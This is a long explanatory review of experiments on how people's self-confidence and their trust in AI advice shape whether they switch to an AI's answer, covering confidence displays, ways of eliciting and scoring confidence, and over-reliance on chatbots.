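### Why trust matters more in the plant

An operator who turns on a pump controller has to predict how it will behave over the next few minutes, and her trust is largely that prediction. A chess player can inspect a suggested move before accepting it, and if she sees that it loses her queen, her general opinion of the AI hardly matters. Whether she can see it depends on her skill, so it makes sense that her opinion of her own skill would count for more. Nobody has tested this by having people do the same task both by handing over control and by reviewing individual suggestions.

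Differences in feedback may also contribute. In the plant experiment with 24 people, faults affected either automatic or manual control, and operators could learn about each by using it. In chess, the player received one message judging a move that could have been her own or the AI's. A bad AI could therefore lower her self-confidence, and some of the AI's effect on her decisions would then appear as an effect of self-confidence.

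The nature of the suggestion can't be the whole explanation, because the same laboratory got a different result when people designed trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges, with an AI that also made suggestions one at a time. According to Carnegie Mellon University, designers were more likely to accept suggestions when they had more confidence in the AI and less likely when they had more confidence in themselves, as Lee and Moray's model would predict. Poor performance changed designers' confidence in the AI, but good performance did not. Their self-confidence fell whether the AI's accuracy improved or declined.

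*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) gives some support to the chess pattern. People with low self-confidence accepted 39.8% of recommendations from an AI whose stated accuracy was 51%, while people with high self-confidence accepted 16.0% overall. But a higher stated accuracy also raised acceptance, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the chess result that trust in an AI is generally unimportant. The safest reading is that self-confidence and trust both matter, and that their relative weight depends on the task.

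### What overall ratings can't show

After the feedback on each puzzle, the player answers the question "How good are you in making good chess moves?" The question is about her ability, so her answer may have little to do with the position in front of her. When she makes her decision on puzzle 12, for example, her latest rating is from the end of puzzle 11, before she had seen puzzle 12.

Two players could both rate themselves "Neutral" throughout and accept 15 of the 30 suggestions, one by accepting the AI's move on the 15 puzzles where she has no idea what to do, and the other by accepting every second suggestion, whatever the position. Their overall ratings and acceptance rates would be identical, even though only the first player let her self-confidence guide each decision. Similarly, the missing correlation in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment doesn't show that self-confidence was irrelevant,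 because their students gave one rating for 60 decisions, some of which must have been much easier than others.

Overall ratings on a verbal scale also can't be checked for calibration. Chong and colleagues coded "Good" as 0.75, but a player who calls herself good has not claimed to be right 75% of the time. Comparing her rating with the AI's 80% accuracy therefore can't show whether she should have followed the AI or her own judgment. She would have to state a probability for each answer to make that comparison possible.

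## What predicts switching to the AI's answer

When people rate their confidence on every case, researchers can check whether people switch to the AI's answer more often on cases they feel less sure about. Some of the most detailed data come from the University of California, Irvine, where participants identified objects in distorted photographs with help from an image classifier.

### Noisy images

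*AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) used 256 photographs from 16 categories, such as chairs, boats and bears, at eight levels of distortion. People recognised nearly all the clear pictures and did little better than guessing on the most distorted ones. Each participant worked with one of three classifiers. Classifier A was less accurate than people on average, B about as accurate and C more accurate. Participants didn't know how accurate their classifier was, but they saw the right answer after every picture.

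Green shading on the 16 categories showed the classifier's confidence. One dark square meant high confidence in a single answer, and several pale squares meant its confidence was spread over several. Participants rated their own confidence as low, medium or high.

In one version, 75 people answered first and then saw the advice. They switched most often when their confidence was low and the classifier's was high, and they switched more often when the classifier was more accurate. In the other version, 60 people saw the advice with the picture. Final accuracy was similar in both versions, at 56–57% with classifier A, 61–62% with B and 65–68% with C. With classifier A, participants were more accurate than they were alone, even though the classifier was less accurate than they were. With B and C, they were about as accurate as the classifier alone.

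If an AI's displayed confidence is well calibrated, its overall accuracy gives no further reason to switch, because an answer shown with 80% confidence has an 80% chance of being right whichever classifier gives it. Participants had good reason to consider overall accuracy only if the displayed confidence was miscalibrated or hard to read from the shade of green that represented it.

### Inferring a switch that nobody sees

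When the advice appears together with the picture, researchers can't observe a switch. The confidence that a participant states doesn't help much either, because she has already seen the advice. Tejeda and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that estimates what she would have answered alone. Every participant also classified 64 pictures without help, and the model uses these answers to estimate each person's ability and each picture's difficulty:

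ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × ability − difficulty

Here p is her chance of being right without help, and s is how much ability matters for that picture. The model also estimates how confident she would have felt, assuming that confidence rises with p but is noisy. If her own answer would have differed from the classifier's, she switches with probability w. When the classifier is right, her chance of ending with the right answer is

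p + (1 − p) × w

Suppose a person would get half of a set of pictures right alone, but gets 80% of them right when she sees the classifier's correct answers. If w is the share of disagreements in which she switches to the classifier's answer, then 0.8 = 0.5 + 0.5 × w, so she switches 60% of the time.

The model has a separate w for each combination of three levels of self-confidence, four levels of AI confidence and three classifiers, 36 in all, so it doesn't assume that the confidence gap drives switching. The estimates followed the same pattern as the switches of people who had answered first, which is good evidence that the method works.

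The model may overestimate switching because it treats all 15 wrong answers to a picture as equally likely, when a blurred dog looks more like a cat than like an oven. Suppose a classifier wrongly answers "cat" on pictures where, without its advice, 50% of people would answer correctly and 20% would say "cat". If a tenth of the other 80% switch, 28% will answer "cat". From those pictures alone, the model's estimate of w would be about 0.26 instead of 0.10.

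Tejeda and colleagues also compared participants' switching with randomly generated policies. The average participant's policy led to higher accuracy than 97% of the random policies with classifier A, 87% with B and 92% with C. This comparison isn't very demanding, because many random policies would have people switch more often when the classifier is less confident.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers compared 132 participants with a harder standard, the accuracy people would reach if they ended with the right answer whenever either they or the classifier had it. Participants came close. The researchers think participants did well partly because everyone is an expert at recognising everyday objects and so knows when a picture is too blurred to judge. Feedback after every picture also let participants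 learn when to believe the classifier.

### Turning the confidence display off

These experiments always showed the classifier's confidence. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers compared 66 people who saw the green shading with 69 who saw only the classifier's top answer. They again used classifiers called A, B and C, but this time A had no training on distorted pictures and was much less accurate than people.

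The display raised the odds that participants changed their first answer by 56% with classifier A and 41% with B, and lowered them by 30% with C. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) If people changed 30% of their answers without the display, they would change about 40% with it when using A and 23% when using C. The display also lowered the odds of a correct final answer by 23% with A, raised them by 14% with C, and made no significant difference to them with B.

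Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that calibration explains the pattern. Classifier A's confidence was the worst calibrated of the three, so the shading may have made bad advice look convincing. Classifier C's shading may have helped confident participants see when they could safely ignore the advice. But classifier A was also the least accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy.

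The display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which may have prompted some changes of answer. Only 41 to 47 people worked with each classifier, divided between the two displays. The reported analysis adjusted for distortion but not for differences between people, so a few participants who changed their answers unusually often could account for part of the effect.

### A test of the confidence gap

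A logistic model can describe how the two kinds of confidence combine:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ − b₁ × self-confidence + b₂ × AI confidence

P is the probability of switching after a disagreement. The constant b₀ is a person's general readiness to switch, which is low in someone who nearly always keeps her own answer. The weights b₁ and b₂ measure how strongly each kind of confidence affects her decision.

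If the two weights are equal, the model simplifies to

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b × (AI confidence − self-confidence)

In this special case, only the confidence gap matters. Lee and Moray built the same restriction into their plant model, where only the difference between trust and self-confidence counts. Testing this restriction requires estimating the two weights separately.

The result also depends on whether confidence enters the model in percentage points or as log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), where c is the confidence written as a probability. Log-odds stretch the scale near 100%, where a few points make a large difference. A calibrated person is wrong one time in 20 at 95% confidence and one time in 100 at 99%.

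| | Person 60%, AI 80% | Person 75%, AI 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in percentage points | 20 | 20 |
| Odds of being right, AI and person | 4 and 1.5 | 19 and 3 |
| Gap in log-odds | ln(4 / 1.5) = 0.98 | ln(19 / 3) = 1.85 |
| Chance that the AI is right | 73% | 86% |

The last row assumes that there are two possible answers, that the person and the AI both have calibrated confidence, and that their errors are unrelated. Under those assumptions, a rational person can decide whether to switch from the gap in log-odds alone, and she should be more willing to switch in the second case.

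Someone who responds to the gap in points will switch equally often in both cases, while someone who responds to the gap in log-odds will switch more often in the second. Someone who responds to points but gives her own confidence more weight than the AI's will switch less often in the second case, because both are 15 points higher and the increase in her own counts for more.

These two cases alone can't settle the matter, because a person who thinks in log-odds but weights her own confidence about 2.25 times as heavily as the AI's would also switch equally often in both. Researchers would need to vary AI confidence while holding self-confidence fixed, for example at 60%, and then compare people with different levels of self-confidence who see the same AI confidence.

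The noisy-image experiments show that both kinds of confidence matter, but they can't settle the question because "medium" confidence doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage.

### Whether to use advice, and how much

In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) estimated the two weights separately. They recruited more than 1,100 people online across all their experiments. The main analysis covers 436 Americans, who each did one of four tasks: dating a painting, recognising a city, detecting sarcasm or guessing whether someone earned at least $50,000.

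Participants answered on a slider between two options, saw advice on the same slider, and could then move their answer. Some believed the advice came from an AI, and others believed it came from people. In fact, it was always the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, sometimes shifted to make it better or worse. Participants read that the advice was 80% accurate, and they got no feedback on individual questions.

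Many participants didn't move the slider at all after seeing the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore propose that people first decide whether to use the advice (activation) and then how far to move (integration). They counted a participant as activated if she moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its width.

The supposed source of the advice affected whether people changed their answers. On the sarcasm task, where most participants thought people would do better than an AI, 34.0% of responses changed after "AI" advice and 39.8% after "human" advice. On the other three tasks, most participants expected the AI to do better, and responses changed about six percentage points more often after "AI" advice than after "human" advice. Among people who changed their answer, the source made no significant difference to the size of the change.

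Participants' self-confidence and the confidence of the advice both predicted whether participants moved their answers (activation). The odds of moving were 44% lower for each standard deviation increase in self-confidence (a weight of −0.584) and 24% higher for each standard deviation increase in the advice's confidence (0.218). Both weights had the same signs among participants in Britain and Asia, and among 37 dermatologists who judged whether to biopsy a skin lesion.

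The weight on self-confidence is 2.7 times the weight on the advice, but this does not by itself rule out a pure gap model, because the weights are per standard deviation and a gap model requires equal weights per point. The advice was an average of many answers, and averages usually vary less than single answers. If self-confidence varied twice as much as the advice, the ratio per point would be only about 1.3.

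Activation also differs from switching, since someone who moves from 90% sure to 80% sure has used the advice but kept her answer. The analysis included cases where the advice agreed with the participant, which left anyone close to the end of the slider little room to move. This would make confident people look less open to advice than they are. Vodrahalli and colleagues have released their data, so others could rerun the analysis on disagreements alone, measuring both kinds of confidence in points and then in log-odds.

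The evidence on how far people move is harder to interpret. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that confident participants moved less. But they scored movement toward the original answer as positive and movement away from it as negative, so the negative weight they found for confidence could also mean that confident participants moved further from their original answers.

AI confidence may matter less when people already think highly of the AI. In the painting task, participants received the same advice, but some read that it was 65% accurate and others that it was 95% accurate. The AI's displayed confidence had no significant effect on activation in the 95% group.

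### Self-confidence without an AI score

Two recent studies recorded participants' self-confidence before every disagreement with the AI but didn't show them how confident the AI was in each case. The studies can therefore estimate how strongly self-confidence predicts switching to the AI's answer, but they can't test whether the gap between a participant's confidence and the AI's predicts it.

In the Raven study mentioned earlier, from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 master's students had to find the missing panel in grids of patterns. All they knew about the AI was that it had been right about 76% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 81.8% of the time if their confidence was at the lowest of five levels, and 35.9% of the time if it was at the highest.

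This fits the earlier figure of 42% lower odds per step (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75), since four steps would lower 81.8% to about 34%. The model adjusted for whether the participant and the AI were right, so the link with confidence wasn't simply due to correctness. But the researchers chose this analysis after collecting the data, and the 206 disagreements came from very few people.

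The students may not have switched in the right cases. The study's accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in only 108 of the 206 disagreements, or 52%. An AI that is right 76% of the time overall can do much worse when someone disagrees with it, because the disagreements leave out the easy puzzles that both get right. A student who was 60% sure of her answer and switched because the AI's advertised accuracy was 76% could have been making a mistake.

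The larger study, *Algorithm, expert, or both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2025), examined whether people rely more on an AI when human experts have chosen the facts it uses. Participants who could choose how the facts were selected preferred a combination of experts and an algorithm, but the selection method made no significant difference to how often people switched to the AI's answer.

The 216 participants judged whether each of 20 patients had heart disease and whether each of 20 football matches was a home win. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and saw the AI's answer only when it differed from theirs. They switched to the AI's answer in 44.8% of 2,669 disagreements. Each extra point of confidence lowered the probability of switching by about 0.49 percentage points on average. An extra 20 points lowered the odds of switching by 43%, about the same as one step on the Raven students'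 scale.

At equal self-confidence, participants were also about 18 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer about patients than about football matches, the same effect as a 36-point drop in confidence. Switching more on football would have served them better, because when they disagreed with the AI, it was right in 69% of football cases but only 53% of medical ones. They got no feedback and no information about the AI's accuracy, so they had to guess where it was more accurate. If they had always switched, they would have been right in 62% of the disagreements instead of 47%.

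### A quiz tournament where AI scores hardly mattered

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found that confidence did not strongly predict switching. They studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. On bonus questions, a team agreed on an answer and then saw both AIs' answers, each with a confidence score and a short explanation. The team could keep its answer, take one of the AIs' or give a new one.

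One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave for their choices. Teams cited the confidence scores in only about 2% of decisions. In 55% they chose an answer that both AIs agreed on, and in about a third they relied on their own knowledge of the subject.

The teams' own confidence did predict whether they switched, so the result mostly concerns the AIs' confidence. When a team's first answer was wrong and at least one AI had offered the right one, confident teams failed to switch 16.9% of the time, while unsure teams failed to 1.1% of the time. Some of the unsure teams probably had no answer to defend, which would exaggerate the difference.

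Teams had good reason to ignore the scores. Different people had built the 16 AIs, so 90% from one could mean something different from 90% from another. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen, correctly, with 87%. Overall, when people and AIs disagreed, choosing by the scores did little better than chance.

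The task also gave players better evidence for judging the AI's answers. Someone who couldn't recall a name may recognise it when an AI suggests it, much as a chess player can check a suggested move. A participant looking at a blurred photograph has less to check, so the shading is more useful. Teams also abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanations cited specific clues from the question.

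Part of the result may come from how influence was measured. The researcher could only note what teams said, and a score can influence a player who never mentions it. The scores also weren't randomized, so AIs with higher scores may have given better explanations too. The study is good evidence that people can disregard uninformative scores when they have better cues, but it doesn't show that they would ignore a well-calibrated score from a single AI.

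### Guessing an AI's confidence

People often see an AI's answer without a confidence score and have to judge for themselves how sure it is. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied these judgments in seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each.

In the first experiment, participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the person or robot seemed, from 0 to 100. They gave higher ratings when the answer was quick or correct. Easier images also raised the ratings, but only when the answer was correct.

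These cues make sense for judging people, who tend to be quicker when they are sure. They may mislead when the advisor is a machine, because a computer's speed may have nothing to do with its certainty. Participants still relied on speed slightly more for the robot than for the person.

They also thought the robot was more confident, with an average rating of 54 against 46 for the person, although the experimenters had generated both sets of choices in the same way. The difference remained when participants read about a "computer algorithm" instead of seeing a robot. It was smaller (63 against 59) when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger population, and there was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

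The last experiment explains why. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and saw whether each answer was correct. Then both algorithms were right 65% of the time, and participants no longer saw which answers were correct. They still rated the previously better algorithm as more confident (59 against 55) because they believed it was more accurate.

The fifth experiment tested whether people also take more advice from an AI than from a person. The 52 participants chose an image, saw advice from a person or an algorithm, and could then reverse their choice. They reversed it in 29.5% of disagreements, and Colombatto and Fleming report that they did so more often when the advice came from the algorithm. The size of the difference is unclear, because the averages from their statistical model imply reversal rates of about 87% for disagreements with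 the algorithm and 61% for those with the person, both too high to be consistent with the overall rate of 29.5%.

Even a large difference wouldn't show that the algorithm's apparent confidence caused it, because participants in this experiment may simply have thought the algorithm was more accurate. They rated neither how confident their advisor seemed nor how confident they were themselves, so nobody can calculate even a perceived confidence gap.

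People can also judge an AI by its answers on cases where they feel sure. Steyvers and Kumar describe research in which people used such cases to adjust how much they relied on an AI, without any feedback. This works well only if they are right to feel sure. Suppose a woman is certain about ten cases but right on only seven, while the AI is right on nine and shares one of her three mistakes. She disagrees with the AI on two cases, so she concludes that it got eight right and she got all ten. Overconfidence can therefore discourage switching in two ways, by raising her opinion of her own answer and by lowering her opinion of the AI.

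## How experimenters measure people's confidence, and what asking changes

Many of the experiments so far recorded people's confidence only in words, such as "medium" or "Good", so researchers can't calculate a confidence gap in percentage points from them. Answering a question about confidence may also change the decision that researchers want to study.

### Six ways of asking

| Format | Example | Can it show calibration? | Main limitation |
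|---|---|---|---|
| Slider from 50% to 100% | "How sure are you that your answer is right?" | Yes, at each level of confidence | No way to say "I now think I was wrong" |
| Short rating scale | "Low, medium or high?" | No | Labels mean different things to different people |
| Probability of one outcome | "How likely is it that this lesion is malignant?" | Yes, for each stated probability | People must decide and rate their confidence at the same time |
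| Interval around an estimate | "Give a range that you're 90% sure contains the right figure" | Only at the stated percentage | Needs a known right figure |
| Bet | "Would you rather bet on your answer or on a lottery with a 70% chance of winning?" | Yes, if the odds vary | Takes time to explain |
| Overall guess at one's score | "How many of the 20 did you get right?" | Only on average | Says nothing about single cases |

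Short rating scales can still measure discrimination, since people should choose "high" more often when they are right. A probability for one outcome is easy to convert into confidence in an answer. Someone who gives a lesion a 20% chance of being malignant is answering "benign" with 80% confidence.

If a person gives twenty ranges and is 90% sure of each, about 18 should contain the right figure. If only 12 do, her ranges are too narrow and she is overconfident. Nobody could run this check on the British GPs who gave ranges for cancer risk, because their patients were fictional and had no true risk to compare with the ranges.

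An overall guess at one's score, like the chess players' overall ratings, can't show which answers a person doubts.

A single bet shows only whether a person's confidence is above or below the lottery's odds. The matching probability method gives an exact figure. The participant states her confidence as a percentage, and a computer draws a random number from 0 to 100. If the number is higher than her figure, she plays a lottery with that percentage chance of winning. Otherwise, she wins if her answer is right. If she is 70% confident but says 90%, a draw of 80 leaves her with what she believes is a 70% chance of winning, when she could have had an 80% chance.

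Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, compared matching probability with a plain rating and with the quadratic payments described below. Matching probability produced confidence measurements closest to those a standard model predicted from people's performance. This favours the method only if the model is right about how confidence arises.

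### Paying for honest confidence

Participants may not think hard about a percentage, or may prefer to look modest. Researchers can give them a reason to be honest by paying them according to a quadratic score. *Postdecision Evidence Integration and Depressive Symptoms* used this one:

points = 100 × [1 − (correct − confidence)²]

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. The average of the squared differences is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Suppose a person believes that her answer has a 70% chance of being right:

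| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong | Average she can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 60% | 84 | 64 | 78 |
| 70% | 91 | 51 | 79 |
| 80% | 96 | 36 | 78 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 70 |

If p is her true belief and c the confidence she states, her expected score is 100 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²]. She controls only the last term, which is zero when she states exactly what she believes.

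If her penalty were proportional to the difference instead of its square, stating 70% would earn her 58 points on average and stating 100% would earn her 70, so she would do best by exaggerating her confidence.

When points are worth money, the quadratic score can lead people who dislike risk to understate their confidence. Stating 70% earns 91 points if the person is right and 51 if she is wrong, while stating 50% earns 75 either way, so she may state 50% to avoid the gamble. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, solved this by paying everyone in chances of winning the same prize. A computer draws a random number, and the person wins if her squared error is smaller than that number. Stating 70% then gives her a 91% chance of the prize if she is right and a 51% chance if she is wrong. Because there is only one prize, she should maximise her chance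 of winning it, whatever her attitude to risk.

Explaining the payment rule in detail can make people less honest. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and then asked them how likely red was. Every student read that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning $8. Students who also saw the exact chances of winning for each possible report gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. The extra false reports were mostly shifted toward 50%.

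The details show students that understating their confidence barely lowers their overall chance of winning and helps them if they are wrong. A student who reports 70% instead of her true belief of 80% lowers her overall chance from 84% to 83%, but raises her chance if the urn turns out to be blue from 36% to 51%. Experimenters therefore have good reason to say only that honest reports give the best chance of winning, and to offer the details on request. One of the 60 students who got this brief version asked for the details. Most earlier studies that Danz and colleagues reviewed had given them to everyone.

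This shift toward 50% can hide overconfidence. Someone who feels 90% sure but reports 80%, and is right 80% of the time, will look perfectly calibrated. In another experiment, Danz and colleagues asked people how they ranked in a group of four on an arithmetic task. Men were more overconfident than women with the brief description, but the difference disappeared with the detailed one.

Paying people for honest reports may not always be worthwhile. Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which such payments improved the reports. But *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, which summarises an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, reports that these methods don't always produce better data than a simple unpaid question.

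### What a first answer changes

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared advice shown immediately with advice shown after people had judged for themselves. The researchers asked 86 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same man. Each person judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with the AI's verdict beside the faces. On another 40, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs, but participants knew only that it could be wrong.

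| Share of all decisions | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown after a contradicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong although the AI was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Wrong after seeing the AI's wrong verdict | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Same mistake as the AI, so no verdict shown | – | 1.9% |
| Right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Participants were more accurate with either kind of advice than alone, and the difference between the two kinds could be due to chance. When people answered first, they ended up with the AI's wrong answer more often (2.8% of decisions against 2.1%), and with its right answer more often too. Kokje and colleagues conclude instead that people are more sceptical of advice after answering first, since they accepted wrong verdicts less often (0.9% against 2.1%), but the 0.9% leaves out cases where people had already made the AI's mistake. The procedure seems to have increased agreement with the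 AI, perhaps because a verdict that appears only when it contradicts someone acts as a warning.

When the AI contradicted them, participants switched 43.6% of the time. They corrected 59% of their wrong first answers and gave up only 16% of their right ones, so they were much better at telling good advice from bad than the people who judged hotel reviews.

Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7, but only after giving a second answer to a pair where the advice had contradicted their first. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they wrongly switched or wrongly kept their answer. When they rightly switched, they were no more confident than when they were wrong. These ratings can't show whether doubt led people to switch, because they came after the decision. They also can't show whether answering first changed confidence, because nobody gave ratings when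 the advice appeared from the start.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a clearer benefit from answering first. Student teachers in China read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. When the recommendation was misleading, students who answered before seeing it got both parts right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for students who saw it first. With good recommendations, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. Answering first may have helped more here because a persuasive paragraph can change how a student understands a scenario, while a one-word verdict on two faces gives no reasons.

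Yan also reports that confidence matched accuracy better among students who answered first. The main measure was the plain difference between confidence and correctness, which, as shown above, can reward exaggeration. Brier scores were also better for students who answered first (0.230 against 0.299), but these scores improve when people get more answers right. Average confidence was 76.7% in both groups when students were right, and 63.3% and 64.8% when they were wrong. Answering first seems to have improved students' answers more than their ability to tell which answers were right.

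### Response times and pupils

Researchers can also look for signs of confidence without asking. Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues (2024), in *What the eyes, confidence, and partner’s identity can tell*, had 14 people judge which of two clouds of dots was moving closer to the vertical. Participants said whether they were sure, saw a partner's answer and could then change their own. They believed the partner was a person in some blocks and a machine in others, but both partners were programmed to be right equally often.

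Participants switched in 54% of disagreements with the "machine" and 35% of those with the "person". Their confidence mattered much more than whether they were right:

| First answer | Switched if it was right | Switched if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 15% | 23% |
| "Not sure" | 61% | 65% |

People took longer to answer when they were unsure. A statistical classifier using only response times could tell "sure" from "not sure" 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pupils widened faster before confident answers, but a classifier using pupil data was right only 54% of the time, even at the time point where it did best. Adding pupil data to response times didn't help.

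These methods can't yet replace asking people how confident they are. The classifiers had to be trained on each participant's own ratings, and they gave only "sure" or "not sure", which can't be compared with an AI's confidence of 80%. People may also answer slowly because they are distracted or habitually cautious. To have their pupils measured, participants had to use a chin rest and hold their gaze steady without blinking. Six of the 21 people recruited didn't finish because of technical problems or difficulty keeping their eyes still, and Sanchez and colleagues excluded a seventh who claimed to be very confident about every answer.

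Asking for help is another sign of doubt. In a separate face-matching experiment, Kokje and colleagues let participants request the AI's verdict. Participants requested it on 26.5% of pairs and agreed with it more often than when it appeared automatically.

### Whether being asked changes the answer

Asking people for their confidence while they are still deciding can make them less accurate. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, flashed two squares on a screen for 0.16 seconds and asked students which had more dots. Students were right 79.2% of the time when they only chose a side and 79.8% when they rated their confidence afterwards. When each button combined a side with a confidence level ("definitely left", "maybe left" and so on), accuracy fell to 71.3%. In a further experiment, delaying the buttons by 4.5 seconds removed the loss,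 so having four buttons instead of two did not cause it.

The sliders that Vodrahalli and Küper used also recorded people's answers and confidence together, so they may have made first answers slightly worse. This risk is probably smaller when people can look at the material again.

Evidence is mixed on whether rating confidence after an answer changes performance. *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019) found that the word "confident" changed people's performance even in a question unrelated to the task, and that rewording the confidence question removed the effect. The word may remind people of what they believe about their own ability. But *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children’s Academic Assessment Performance?* followed 795 schoolchildren and found that rating their confidence made no difference to their test results in Chinese or mathematics.

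None of these experiments involved advice. Someone who has just reported 55% confidence may be more willing to switch because she has noticed her doubt, while someone who has just reported 95% may feel committed to her answer. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of participants for their confidence before showing the advice and comparing how often each half switches.

### One-step decisions at work

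Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners are likely to reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials see the system's rating and either confirm or modify it, and that they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. They never record a judgment of their own, so researchers can't tell how often officials defer to the system, let alone calculate a confidence gap.

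Agudo and colleagues imitated this one-step decision with 150 people in Spain, who judged defendants from witness statements. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. But the first group hadn't yet seen the wrong advice, so this difference doesn't show that answering first protects people from it. After they saw the advice, 43.2% gave the right final answer, compared with 34.2% in the one-step group, a difference that could be due to chance.

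Laboratory participants also usually have to give an answer, whereas someone at work may be able to order a test or ask a colleague. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with no money at stake said "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When an experiment makes people answer before they see the advice, those who would have said "I don't know" have to guess, and some of the switches counted at low confidence will replace these forced guesses.

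Showing advice alongside the work doesn't always make people follow it more. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who used an AI while working on a diagnosis agreed with it less than doctors who consulted it as a separate step. But the separate-step group had only five doctors and the other group had six, three of them trainees, so differences between the doctors could explain the result.

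## Asking a language model for help and judging the result

In most of the experiments so far, people saw the AI's answer whether or not they wanted it. People using a language-model chatbot such as ChatGPT have to decide to ask. They often ask before they have an answer of their own to switch from, and the reply usually comes without a confidence score.

The wording of a reply can mislead people about how sure the AI is. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the psychologist Danny Oppenheimer warns that users may not be sceptical enough because chatbots state wrong answers confidently. Length can mislead people too. Koch's *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations raised their confidence in a language model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

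In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people consult a chatbot while answering reasoning questions. Participants used it on more than half of the questions, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. After opening the chat, they followed correct advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80%. Their accuracy was 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong, compared with 46% for people working alone.

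The 80% includes people who would have been wrong anyway, as does the broad measure of over-reliance. The fall in right answers from 46% to 31%, a loss of about a third, is a better guide to the harm.

Someone who is sure she can do a task may still ask a chatbot for help because she expects it to be quicker. Across three studies with 2,691 participants, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimated how much time and effort a chatbot would save them on simple tasks.

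### Who asked for help planning an event

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Clara Colombatto, Sean Rintel and Lev Tankelevitch studied the decision to ask an AI for advice. They had 200 Americans plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat, and offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event. Before and after writing each plan, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. They could press a button to see advice that GPT-4 had written in advance. They could not edit the prompt, so their skill at writing prompts did not affect the advice.

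Participants asked for advice on 81% of events, and 126 of them asked every time. An increase of one standard deviation in self-confidence divided the odds of asking by about 5.4, while the same increase in confidence in the AI multiplied them by about 5.2. For someone with an 81% chance of asking, the increase in self-confidence would lower that chance to about 44%, and the increase in confidence in the AI would raise it to about 96%. The effect of one kind of confidence did not detectably depend on the level of the other.

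These nearly equal and opposite effects fit Lee and Moray's plant model. But they are measured per standard deviation, not per point, and they concern participants' own ratings of the AI, so they can't show whether people would respond equally to a confidence score that the AI displayed.

Participants gave no first answer, so the researchers couldn't count switches. Instead, they measured reliance by converting two texts into lists of numbers and comparing the lists' directions, a measure called cosine similarity. A score of 1 means the lists point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Fifty-three percent of the plans people wrote after asking for advice scored above 0.8, compared with 5% of those written without it.

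Among people who asked, an increase of one standard deviation in self-confidence was associated with a similarity score 0.03 lower, and the same increase in confidence in the AI with a score 0.02 higher. Again, the two did not interact significantly. The effects may be small partly because self-confident people often hadn't asked, which left less variation in self-confidence among those who had. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of reliance, since two people planning a dinner party will both mention a guest list even if neither has seen the other's plan.

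### How advice changed confidence

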